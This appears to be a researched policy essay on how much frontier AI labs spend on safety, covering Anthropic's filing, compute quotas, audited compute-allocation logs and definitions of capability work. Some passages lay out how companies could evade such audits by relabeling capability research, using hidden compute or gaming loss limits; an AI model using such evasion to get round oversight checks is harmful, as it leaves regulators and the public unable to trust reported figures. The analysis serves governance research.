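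According to Sacra's summary, Anthropic's prospectus lists safety itself as a business risk, because stronger safeguards can limit where the company deploys its models or delay their release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company plays down both the danger from AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also reads the filing as a refusal to slow down alone. Anthropic's central plan is to use AI to improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it wants the whole industry to adopt the other measures for slowing development. A prospectus is partly a sales document, so Anthropic had good reason to sound like a normal company. But investors will hold it to what it told them, so the filing is better evidence of its plans than a blog post would be.

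A company also gives up revenue for safety when it turns down sales. Sacra reports Anthropic's estimate that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. On revenue of $33.242 billion, that is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, which Anthropic could lose by enforcing its rules strictly. Some of that loss may not be a cost of safety, because some customers may have broken only commercial terms. Still, it could easily exceed what the company spends on alignment research. Neither this loss nor revenue lost to a delayed launch would appear in a safety budget, which records only the cost of the work, one of Leike's three alignment taxes.

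Anthropic's competitors provide even less useful information about safety spending. SpaceX, which includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, filed financial information in late May 2026 (Michigan Public, 2026) and sold shares in June. Because SpaceX also builds rockets, its total research spending is a poor guide to its AI spending, let alone its spending on AI safety. OpenAI's share sale is now likely to happen next year, according to Parekh's *AI: Anthropic's S-1* (2026).

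### What the law requires

Accounting rules are meant to help investors judge whether a company will make money, so company accounts don't necessarily show how much is spent on safety. AI safety laws are another possible source. The best-known American one is California's SB 53, passed in 2025. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain that it lets AI companies design their own risk management methods but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those methods, so that government bodies can check their claims. New York, with its RAISE Act, and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

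None of this appears to require a spending figure, and neither does the European Union's AI Act. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computing power used in training, but that figure measures the size of the training run and need not reveal anything about safety research. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, requires public benefit corporations to report periodically on how they have served the people they affect. Chakravorti points out that Anthropic's disclosures describe its efforts rather than their results.

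There is a good reason not to require labs to report safety spending. Regulators mostly want to know whether a safeguard works, and an expensive one may not. The filter Anthropic first tested against jailbreaks cost much more to run than its successors, but the lower cost doesn't mean the company became less safe. Without a reporting requirement, though, outsiders cannot check a promise like the one OpenAI made in 2023.

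### Counting papers and people

Some outsiders have tried to estimate how much safety research labs do from what they publish. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. He used a Gemini model to estimate from the titles how likely each item was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. The curves he fitted to each company's share of safety research over time showed OpenAI's rising, DeepMind's rising slightly and Anthropic's clearly falling. Finke concluded that Anthropic had earned its reputation as the safety company mostly around 2023, and that people who judged only by recent output might rank it level with OpenAI.

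The result is interesting, but the method has serious faults, several of which Finke acknowledges. A minor post counts as much as a project that took a year. A post on a company's front page also isn't comparable to a paper in an index, and the companies' confidence intervals overlap or nearly do. The model based its estimates only on titles, and it is hard to tell from a title such as *Let's Verify Step by Step* that OpenAI defended the work partly on safety grounds. Finke also rounded the estimates, so an item with a 55% chance of being about safety counted in full, and one with a 45% chance didn't count at all. Rounding is a particularly bad way to treat work that serves both safety and capability.

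Commenters on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* raised two more problems. One pointed out that Finke's program had missed a separate alignment blog, the only place where many of Anthropic's safety posts appear. This could account for some of the decline. Another argued that the question can't be answered from public sources, because leading labs rarely publish research that would improve their best models, while many still publish safety work. DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to language models, which makes its safety share look smaller.

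The bias from unpublished work could be very large. Suppose a lab has 100 capability projects and 20 safety projects, so safety makes up 17% of its research. If it publishes 10 of the capability projects and 15 of the safety projects, safety makes up 60% of its papers. If it becomes more secretive and publishes only 5 capability projects, that share rises to 75%, even though its research hasn't changed. Trends in the share of safety papers are therefore unreliable too. Finke had expected labs to publish their successful capability results after about six months, but the commenter replied that they mostly don't.

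Headcounts avoid this problem but have others. The Superalignment team had about 25 members at the end, and a headcount would have included them as safety researchers even while OpenAI's managers were refusing them chips. A headcount also wouldn't show that staff are on loan or spend half their time on a product. Finke recommends the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which grades AI companies, as a much better version of his exercise. Grades may be a better guide to how careful a company is, but they can't be used to work out how much it spends on safety.

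Epoch AI has estimated how three AI companies spend their money. Its figures for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai come from documents the companies published when they sold shares in January 2026. Its figures for Anthropic, which Epoch calls somewhat speculative, come from press reports.

| Share of total spending | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
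|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and development | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | – | 27% | 15% |

The table has no category for safety. Research compute is the largest category at all three companies, and a lab could shift a good deal of it from capability to safety, or back, without changing any number in the table.

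Leike's guess of 5 to 20% for GPT-3 is still the most direct estimate from somebody involved, but it covers only one model, and much of the work also made the model a better product.

### Proposed quotas

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called for labs to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. By 2026 most new proposals were for shares of computing power instead.

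AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the US government require leading AI companies to use a minimum share of their compute for safety research or donate it to safety nonprofits. The minimum would start at around 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies used it all for capabilities instead, and could later rise to about 25%. Companies would also have to use about 70% of their compute to serve customers, which would leave only 5% for capability research. They would publish the results of their safety work, and most of the code, so they would gain little by passing off capability research as safety research.

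The LessWrong user ptd (2026) explains the choice of 25% more concretely in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*. The figure is the midpoint of an estimate that safety accounts for at least 20 to 30% of the cost of building a nuclear plant. The deadline is a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one number. The strongest public model scored 169 at the time of what ptd considers the most damaging AI attack so far, which cost roughly $3 billion to $6 billion. In the post, ptd assumes that every five points double the danger, so going from $6 billion to the Chernobyl disaster's cost of about $700 billion takes about seven doublings, or 35 points, which gives a score of 204.

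ptd acknowledges that this is heavily simplified. There is no reason to think that damage doubles every five points, or that software needs the same share of safety spending as a reactor. But any specific number would be somewhat arbitrary, and ptd mainly wants companies to commit to spending a set amount on safety when a defined event occurs. OpenAI's pledge specified a percentage, but there was no agreed way to apply it. ptd thinks 25% would be far too little for AI that capable, but proposes it because companies might accept it.

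The percentages aren't directly comparable because they are shares of different things. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on compute for customers. A third of the research compute would have cost about $1.4 billion, while a quarter of all the compute would have cost $1.7 billion. So a 25% quota can require more spending than a 33% quota, at least if one counts only compute and leaves out the salaries that a research budget also includes.

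Another approach is to limit capability research directly. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, consider capping it at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They and Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, also want companies to publish audited reports of their compute use. In Larsen and Dean's sample report, which doesn't describe a real lab, 64% of compute goes to capability research and 4% to other research.

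A safety quota doesn't specify where the compute would come from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. Taking it from customers reduces their service now but doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but customers wait longer for better models. In the model, taking it from customers is the better option when they stand to gain a lot from the finished technology. Otherwise, it makes sense to take some from capability research as well.

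In one version of the model, developing AI at full speed has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. Taking compute from customers and spending it on safety early lowers this to 51%. When the initial risk is 25%, the same change lowers it to 14%. In both cases, the best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research did at most one percentage point better. These numbers depend on how much the model assumes safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured, so they are better for comparing policies than for predicting what a quota would achieve.

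Gan also finds that committing to a fixed safety share in advance has little downside, even before anyone knows how well safety research will work, unless that research also advances capability. The AI Futures Project's estimates assume that spending 25% of compute on safety would advance capability as much as spending another 5% on capability research. Its plan sets aside only 5% for capability research, so this side effect would double the effective amount, and a side effect twice as large would triple it.

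## Can a safety budget be separated from capability spending?

A safety quota works only if someone can tell which compute went to safety. Auditors can count chips, and cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but Gan notes it is harder to tell safety research from capability research. Some researchers doubt the distinction makes sense at all.

Andrew Critch, a longtime AI safety researcher, argues in the 2024 essay *Safety isn't safety without a social model* that no technical field helps humanity regardless of who applies its results. If he is right, nobody can identify beneficial research by its subject. Sam Marks's point about alignment work on commercial models supports a similar conclusion. If people who aren't mainly motivated by safety can do this work, nobody can identify it as safety research by looking at the task or at who is doing it.

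Richard Ngo thinks the distinction between safety and capabilities research was once meaningful, but that alignment researchers eroded it by driving so much of AI's progress. Ren and colleagues want to restore it by counting as safety only research whose goals are measurably separate from general capability. Larsen and Dean want only a line that is good enough to regulate with, and accept that there will be many edge cases.

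Part of this disagreement is about what to classify. Critch and Ngo care about how research eventually affects the world, which nobody can determine from a budget. Larsen and Dean want to classify the jobs that run on a company's chips. A company can at least record that a job tested a model's hacking skills, whatever anyone later does with the result.

### One lab, three safety budgets

Suppose a lab has 40 units of research compute. Here are three ways to work out how many of them go to safety:

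| Activity | Units | Safety by stated purpose | Without dual-purpose work | Only what the lab wouldn't buy commercially |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and reinforcement learning | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preference and instruction training | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| AI graders | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Evaluations | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Interpretability | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Safeguards | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 40 | 16 (40%) | 5 (12.5%) | 3 (7.5%) |

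A company could honestly report the 40% figure, because preference training and AI graders both had a safety rationale. But both also improve the product, and excluding them cuts the figure to 12.5%. The last column also excludes half of the spending on evaluations and safeguards, which brings the figure down to 7.5%. The assumption is that the company would pay for that half anyway, because it has to know what its product can do and may need safeguards before it can sell a powerful model.

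People who ask what a lab spends on safety often want to know how much it is willing to give up, and 7.5% is the closest answer. It is also the hardest figure to check, because it depends on what the lab would do if it cared only about profit. The figure can also change when spending doesn't. If customers start to insist on better safeguards, the lab will have a commercial reason to buy both units, and its safety share will fall to 5%.

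The 40% figure is the easiest to inflate. If the lab describes 4 of its 24 units of pretraining and reinforcement learning as training for honesty, its safety share rises to 50% without any change in the computation. The share also depends on which compute is included in the total. If the lab uses another 40 units to serve customers, safety's share of all its compute is 20% by stated purpose and just under 4% by the narrowest count.

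### Anthropic's estimate of 6%

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three things for the public to track: how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a lab divides its compute. Anthropic also estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute from July 13 to 20, and AI-driven research about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

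This is more informative than a pledge, but it covers only one week and, as Gan points out, relies on best-effort labels. A single large training run could change the figure a lot. If safety work uses 3 units of compute every week, its share is 6% when all research uses 50 units and 3% when a large run raises the total to 100. Anthropic doesn't seem to keep regular accounts of this sort either. Its registration statement says it plans and assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

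The 6% is also a share of research compute, not of all compute. Gan infers from the registration statement that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. The other 73% or more went to research, model development, internal use and free users. If research and development used all of that 73%, safety's share of the total would be a little over 4%, slightly below the 5% at which the AI Futures Project would start its safety quota. This estimate is rough because it combines data from one week in July with accounts for the preceding six months.

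### Keeping a log of every job

In November 2026 Lifland proposed a more systematic version, called verified compute allocation disclosures. Companies would regularly report how they divide their compute among uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and outside auditors would check the reports. Lifland's main argument is that almost any rule for slowing AI development, short of switching off the chips, needs something like this. For example, if a company must get approval before each large training run, somebody still has to make sure it isn't training a model on unmonitored chips. Auditors would therefore have to confirm that the company uses its visible compute as it claims, and that it has no hidden compute.

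A week later Larsen and Dean worked out the procedure. A company would log every job it runs, with the person or account responsible, the type of chip and the time used. For a research job, the log would include the code and data. It would also link each job to the agents and other jobs it started, and to any agent that started it, which matters now that AI agents launch experiments themselves. When the company runs a model for customers, the log would record which model ran and how much text it processed. It would also include the transcript, unless the customer's agreement forbids keeping it.

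The company would then convert its different chips into a common unit and add up the hours. People and AI classifiers would sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. The company would also estimate how much of its compute was idle, such as spare chips and new racks not yet in use. It would list customer conversations that it later trains on separately, because they contribute to capability.

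Larsen and Dean suggest publishing the results every two weeks, along with an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. Each report would describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capability category, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. At first, companies could include the reports in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires. Larsen and Dean want to move them as soon as possible to documents that carry real penalties for false statements, such as financial disclosures. They expect companies would then do a lot of internal checking, because their chief executives and boards would want to be sure they weren't lying.

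### What counts as capability work

Under Larsen and Dean's rule, compute counts as capability compute if it improves capability at all, even if the work also improves safety. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, training more capable models, and running models in support of either. They admit that capability compute is hard to define precisely, but they think the exact wording matters little as long as a company can't make large capability gains with compute it hasn't counted as capability compute.

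In the invented lab, this rule reclassifies preference training and AI graders as capability spending, which then accounts for at least 35 of the 40 units. Interpretability might also be reclassified if the researchers use it to guide training. The rule also counts some work as capability spending even though it doesn't make models better at anything. Larsen and Dean list data filtering as a typical capability activity, which it usually is, but O'Brien and colleagues filtered their training data to remove dangerous biology.

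In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count harmless work as capability work than miss real capability work. They want a definition that still slows AI when companies reframe their projects to get around it, and that lets experts agree on how to classify a project even if they disagree about how useful it is. Counting everything an AI company does as capability work would meet both tests, but they prefer a narrower definition. It lets companies use their remaining compute for safety and lets outsiders keep using the models, which spreads power and information about what the models can do. If the narrower definition proves too hard to apply, they would drop the exemptions for safety work or product development.

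Counting every doubtful project as capability research is sensible for a cap on that research, but it will make safety spending look smaller than it is. The remaining projects can also include narrow product development, which isn't safety research. So the 4% for "non-capabilities" research in Larsen and Dean's sample report can't be used as a measure of the lab's safety budget.

### Relabeling and small experiments

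A company under a cap gains by calling its capability research something else. Larsen and Dean concede that their basic procedure couldn't withstand the pressure of a real slowdown. The attacks that worry them most include running research on compute outside the company and misclassifying capability work. Both can happen without anyone intending to deceive, as researchers learn which descriptions get a project approved. Larsen and Dean want companies to state explicitly that they do neither. They also warn that executives might lie or staff might conspire without the leadership's knowledge.

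The random descriptions would catch large-scale relabeling fairly reliably. If a fraction q of the compute outside the capability category really belongs in it, the chance that at least one of 30 descriptions comes from the mislabeled part is:

1 − (1 − q)^30

For q = 10%, the probability is 96%. For q = 1%, it is only 26%, but a year of fortnightly reports would contain 780 descriptions, and at least one would almost certainly come from the mislabeled work. Somebody would still have to recognize it, which could be difficult for a project like step-by-step grading, whose developers had a safety argument for a method that mainly raised mathematics scores.

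Larsen and Dean think further measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that error let a company hide capability research equal to 6% of all its compute, a company reporting 15%, the cap Larsen and Dean consider, would really be using 21%. In Gan's model, the pace of research grows with the square root of its compute, so cutting capability research from 64% of compute to 15% would reduce the pace to 48% of what it was. With the hidden research, the pace would be 57% of the original, so the cap would still slow the company down a great deal.

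The same error would make a small safety share almost meaningless, because a company that reported spending 4% on safety might be spending nothing. It would also weaken a very tight cap on capability research. The AI Futures Project's plan leaves 5% for that research, and a company that secretly used 11% would get more than double its allowance.

Compute is also an imperfect measure of how much a project advances capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities, and that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. An idea that needs little compute can advance capability more than a large training run. Westover and Sheffield treat activities that use little compute as negligible, but the history of preference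 training suggests that they can matter. InstructGPT's preference stage would have looked trivial in a compute report because it took about 1.6% as much compute as GPT-3's training.

However, the final run understates the cost of a new method, because researchers usually have to try many things that don't work. Jan Leike guessed that the whole alignment effort cost several times more. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A cap would therefore also slow the search for better algorithms, though less predictably than it would slow large training runs. Lifland wants any limit to cover this search, because a rule that delayed only the training runs would let an overhang of unused methods build up.

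### Who checks the accounts

In September 2026 six AI and chip companies agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models. Internal teams are to make sure the controls work, independent auditors are to assess them, and a board committee is to oversee the results. But as Gan points out, the accord doesn't set an amount of compute for safety research. An auditor could find that every control works without learning how much the company spends on safety.

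Anthropic plans to go further and embed evaluators from several outside organizations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators would monitor measures like the compute figures the company released in September. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives some idea of what to expect. METR had a high level of access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and it could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

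If that reason is sincere, publishing the evidence for a risk assessment can itself advance capabilities. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to withhold the information, because it would help competitors. METR had secured the right to tell readers that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. This is a useful protection, but readers still have to trust METR's judgment about evidence they can't see, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

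Compute shares should be easier to publish than descriptions of 30 research projects every two weeks, because a percentage reveals little about how a company trains its models. A company would probably ask to redact the most interesting descriptions, which may be the ones outsiders most need to read.

### If safety research also advances capability

Gan's economic model gives some idea of how much the overlap matters. The lab in the model starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger at every later stage, at a speed of:

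0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share / 5%)

Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, because the lab learns some things by studying the models it has deployed. Quadrupling the share of compute used for safety, from the starting 5% to 20%, therefore raises the speed of learning only from 1 to 1.5.

A regulator in the model has to fix the shares before anyone knows how productive safety research will be. In ten of the 13 possibilities Gan tested, safety research had no effect on capability, and the fixed rule left the chance of catastrophe at most 0.28 percentage points higher than the best choice made with full knowledge. In the other three, each unit of safety compute also advanced capability as much as a fifth of a unit of capability research, and the gap reached 5.9 percentage points under the model's standard limit on how much service customers can lose.

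The regulator bought too little safety research because it didn't know that the research also speeds up AI. This side effect brings customers better models sooner, which makes up for some of the service they lose, so a regulator who knew about it could have bought more. The side effect cancels very little of the safety benefit. With a fixed safety share of 14.5%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58.1% without the side effect and to 58.7% with it.

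This result depends heavily on safety research being productive. If it is a quarter as productive, the same rule lowers the risk only from 97.9% to 96.8%. A side effect of one-fifth is also an assumption, and some past safety work probably had a much larger one. Ouyang and colleagues judged that a unit of compute spent on safety for InstructGPT helped their customers more than a unit spent on ordinary scaling.

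Under Gan's formula for the pace of research, the effect of raising a lab's safety share depends on where the compute comes from. Suppose a lab raises that share from 5% to 14.5% by taking compute from customers. If a unit of safety compute advances capability one-fifth as much as a unit of capability research, capability research speeds up by about 2%. If it advances capability just as much, the speedup is about 8%. But if the lab takes the compute from capability research instead, progress can't speed up unless the safety work advances capability more than the research it replaces. A regulator who is unsure how much safety work advances capability therefore has a good reason to have safety compute come from capability research.

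Gan reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. When a lab already devotes a large share of its compute to capability research, taking away a little causes only a short delay. In the model, capability research is the better source of extra safety compute once it uses more than 64% of the total. Anthropic's 73% is above this threshold, but it includes free users and internal use. If these account for 10 of the 73 points, the share is 63% and capability research may no longer be the better source, so even the choice of where to take safety compute from depends on how a company classifies its compute.

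The model also suggests that a constant percentage for safety is a poor target. Among plans that change the shares once and take compute only from customers, the best one Gan found gives safety about 26% at first and returns it to 5% after 30% of the capability gains. This works better because early safety knowledge protects against more of the danger to come, and customers lose less while models are weaker. When the share dropped, a lab following this plan would look as if it were abandoning safety.

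### Which figures could mean something

The AI Futures Project would have auditors check only that a company publishes its safety work, so they wouldn't have to separate safety research from capability research. Outsiders could then easily spot the worst abuses. But publishing capability research mislabeled as safety work removes only the company's private advantage, and may spread the capability gain more widely, as it did with preference training.

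Regulators could also limit capability directly instead of budgets. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. He proposed that labs agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's record. He calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning done after pretraining.

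Companies could also game the limit. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Suppose one token in 200 contains a Z, and the model gives each of these a probability of one in a million. Its loss on those tokens is 13.8. If its loss on all other tokens averages 1.6, its overall loss is about 1.66. Under OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, halving the training compute would raise the loss by about the same amount, but avoiding Z would leave the model just as useful. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on loss would be good, though less good than other proposals. The limit also wouldn't measure how much a company spends on safety.

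The most useful figures would be for named activities rather than a total. A lab could report its compute for dangerous-capability evaluations, for filters that screen customers' requests, for unlearning, and for interpretability that doesn't feed into training. Readers could then decide which of these to count as safety. If the definitions stayed the same, they could also see whether a lab was cutting its evaluations while its training runs grew. Preference training and AI graders would have their own lines, because there is no principled way to divide their compute between safety and capability. A lab that claims a method improves safety without improving capability could publish capability scores with and without the method, which is better evidence than the project's title.

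A cap on capability research could work as well, because it doesn't require anyone to settle what safety research is. A project counts toward the cap unless the company shows that it belongs outside. Capability research is also such a large category that errors of a few percentage points wouldn't hide a real change. Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, would rather restrict the models a company can use internally. In reply, elifland and romeo's *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) compares a cap with rules that let companies do AI research only with older or weaker models. They rate the cap as about equally good or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two.

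But a company can meet a cap without doing any more for safety. In Larsen and Dean's example of a company that has cut back, capability research falls from 64% of compute to 19%, and most of the freed compute goes to customers, whose share rises from 19% to 51%. Research outside the capability category rises only from 4% to 11%, and some of that could be product development. Readers would still need figures for named activities to tell whether the slowdown leads to more safety work.
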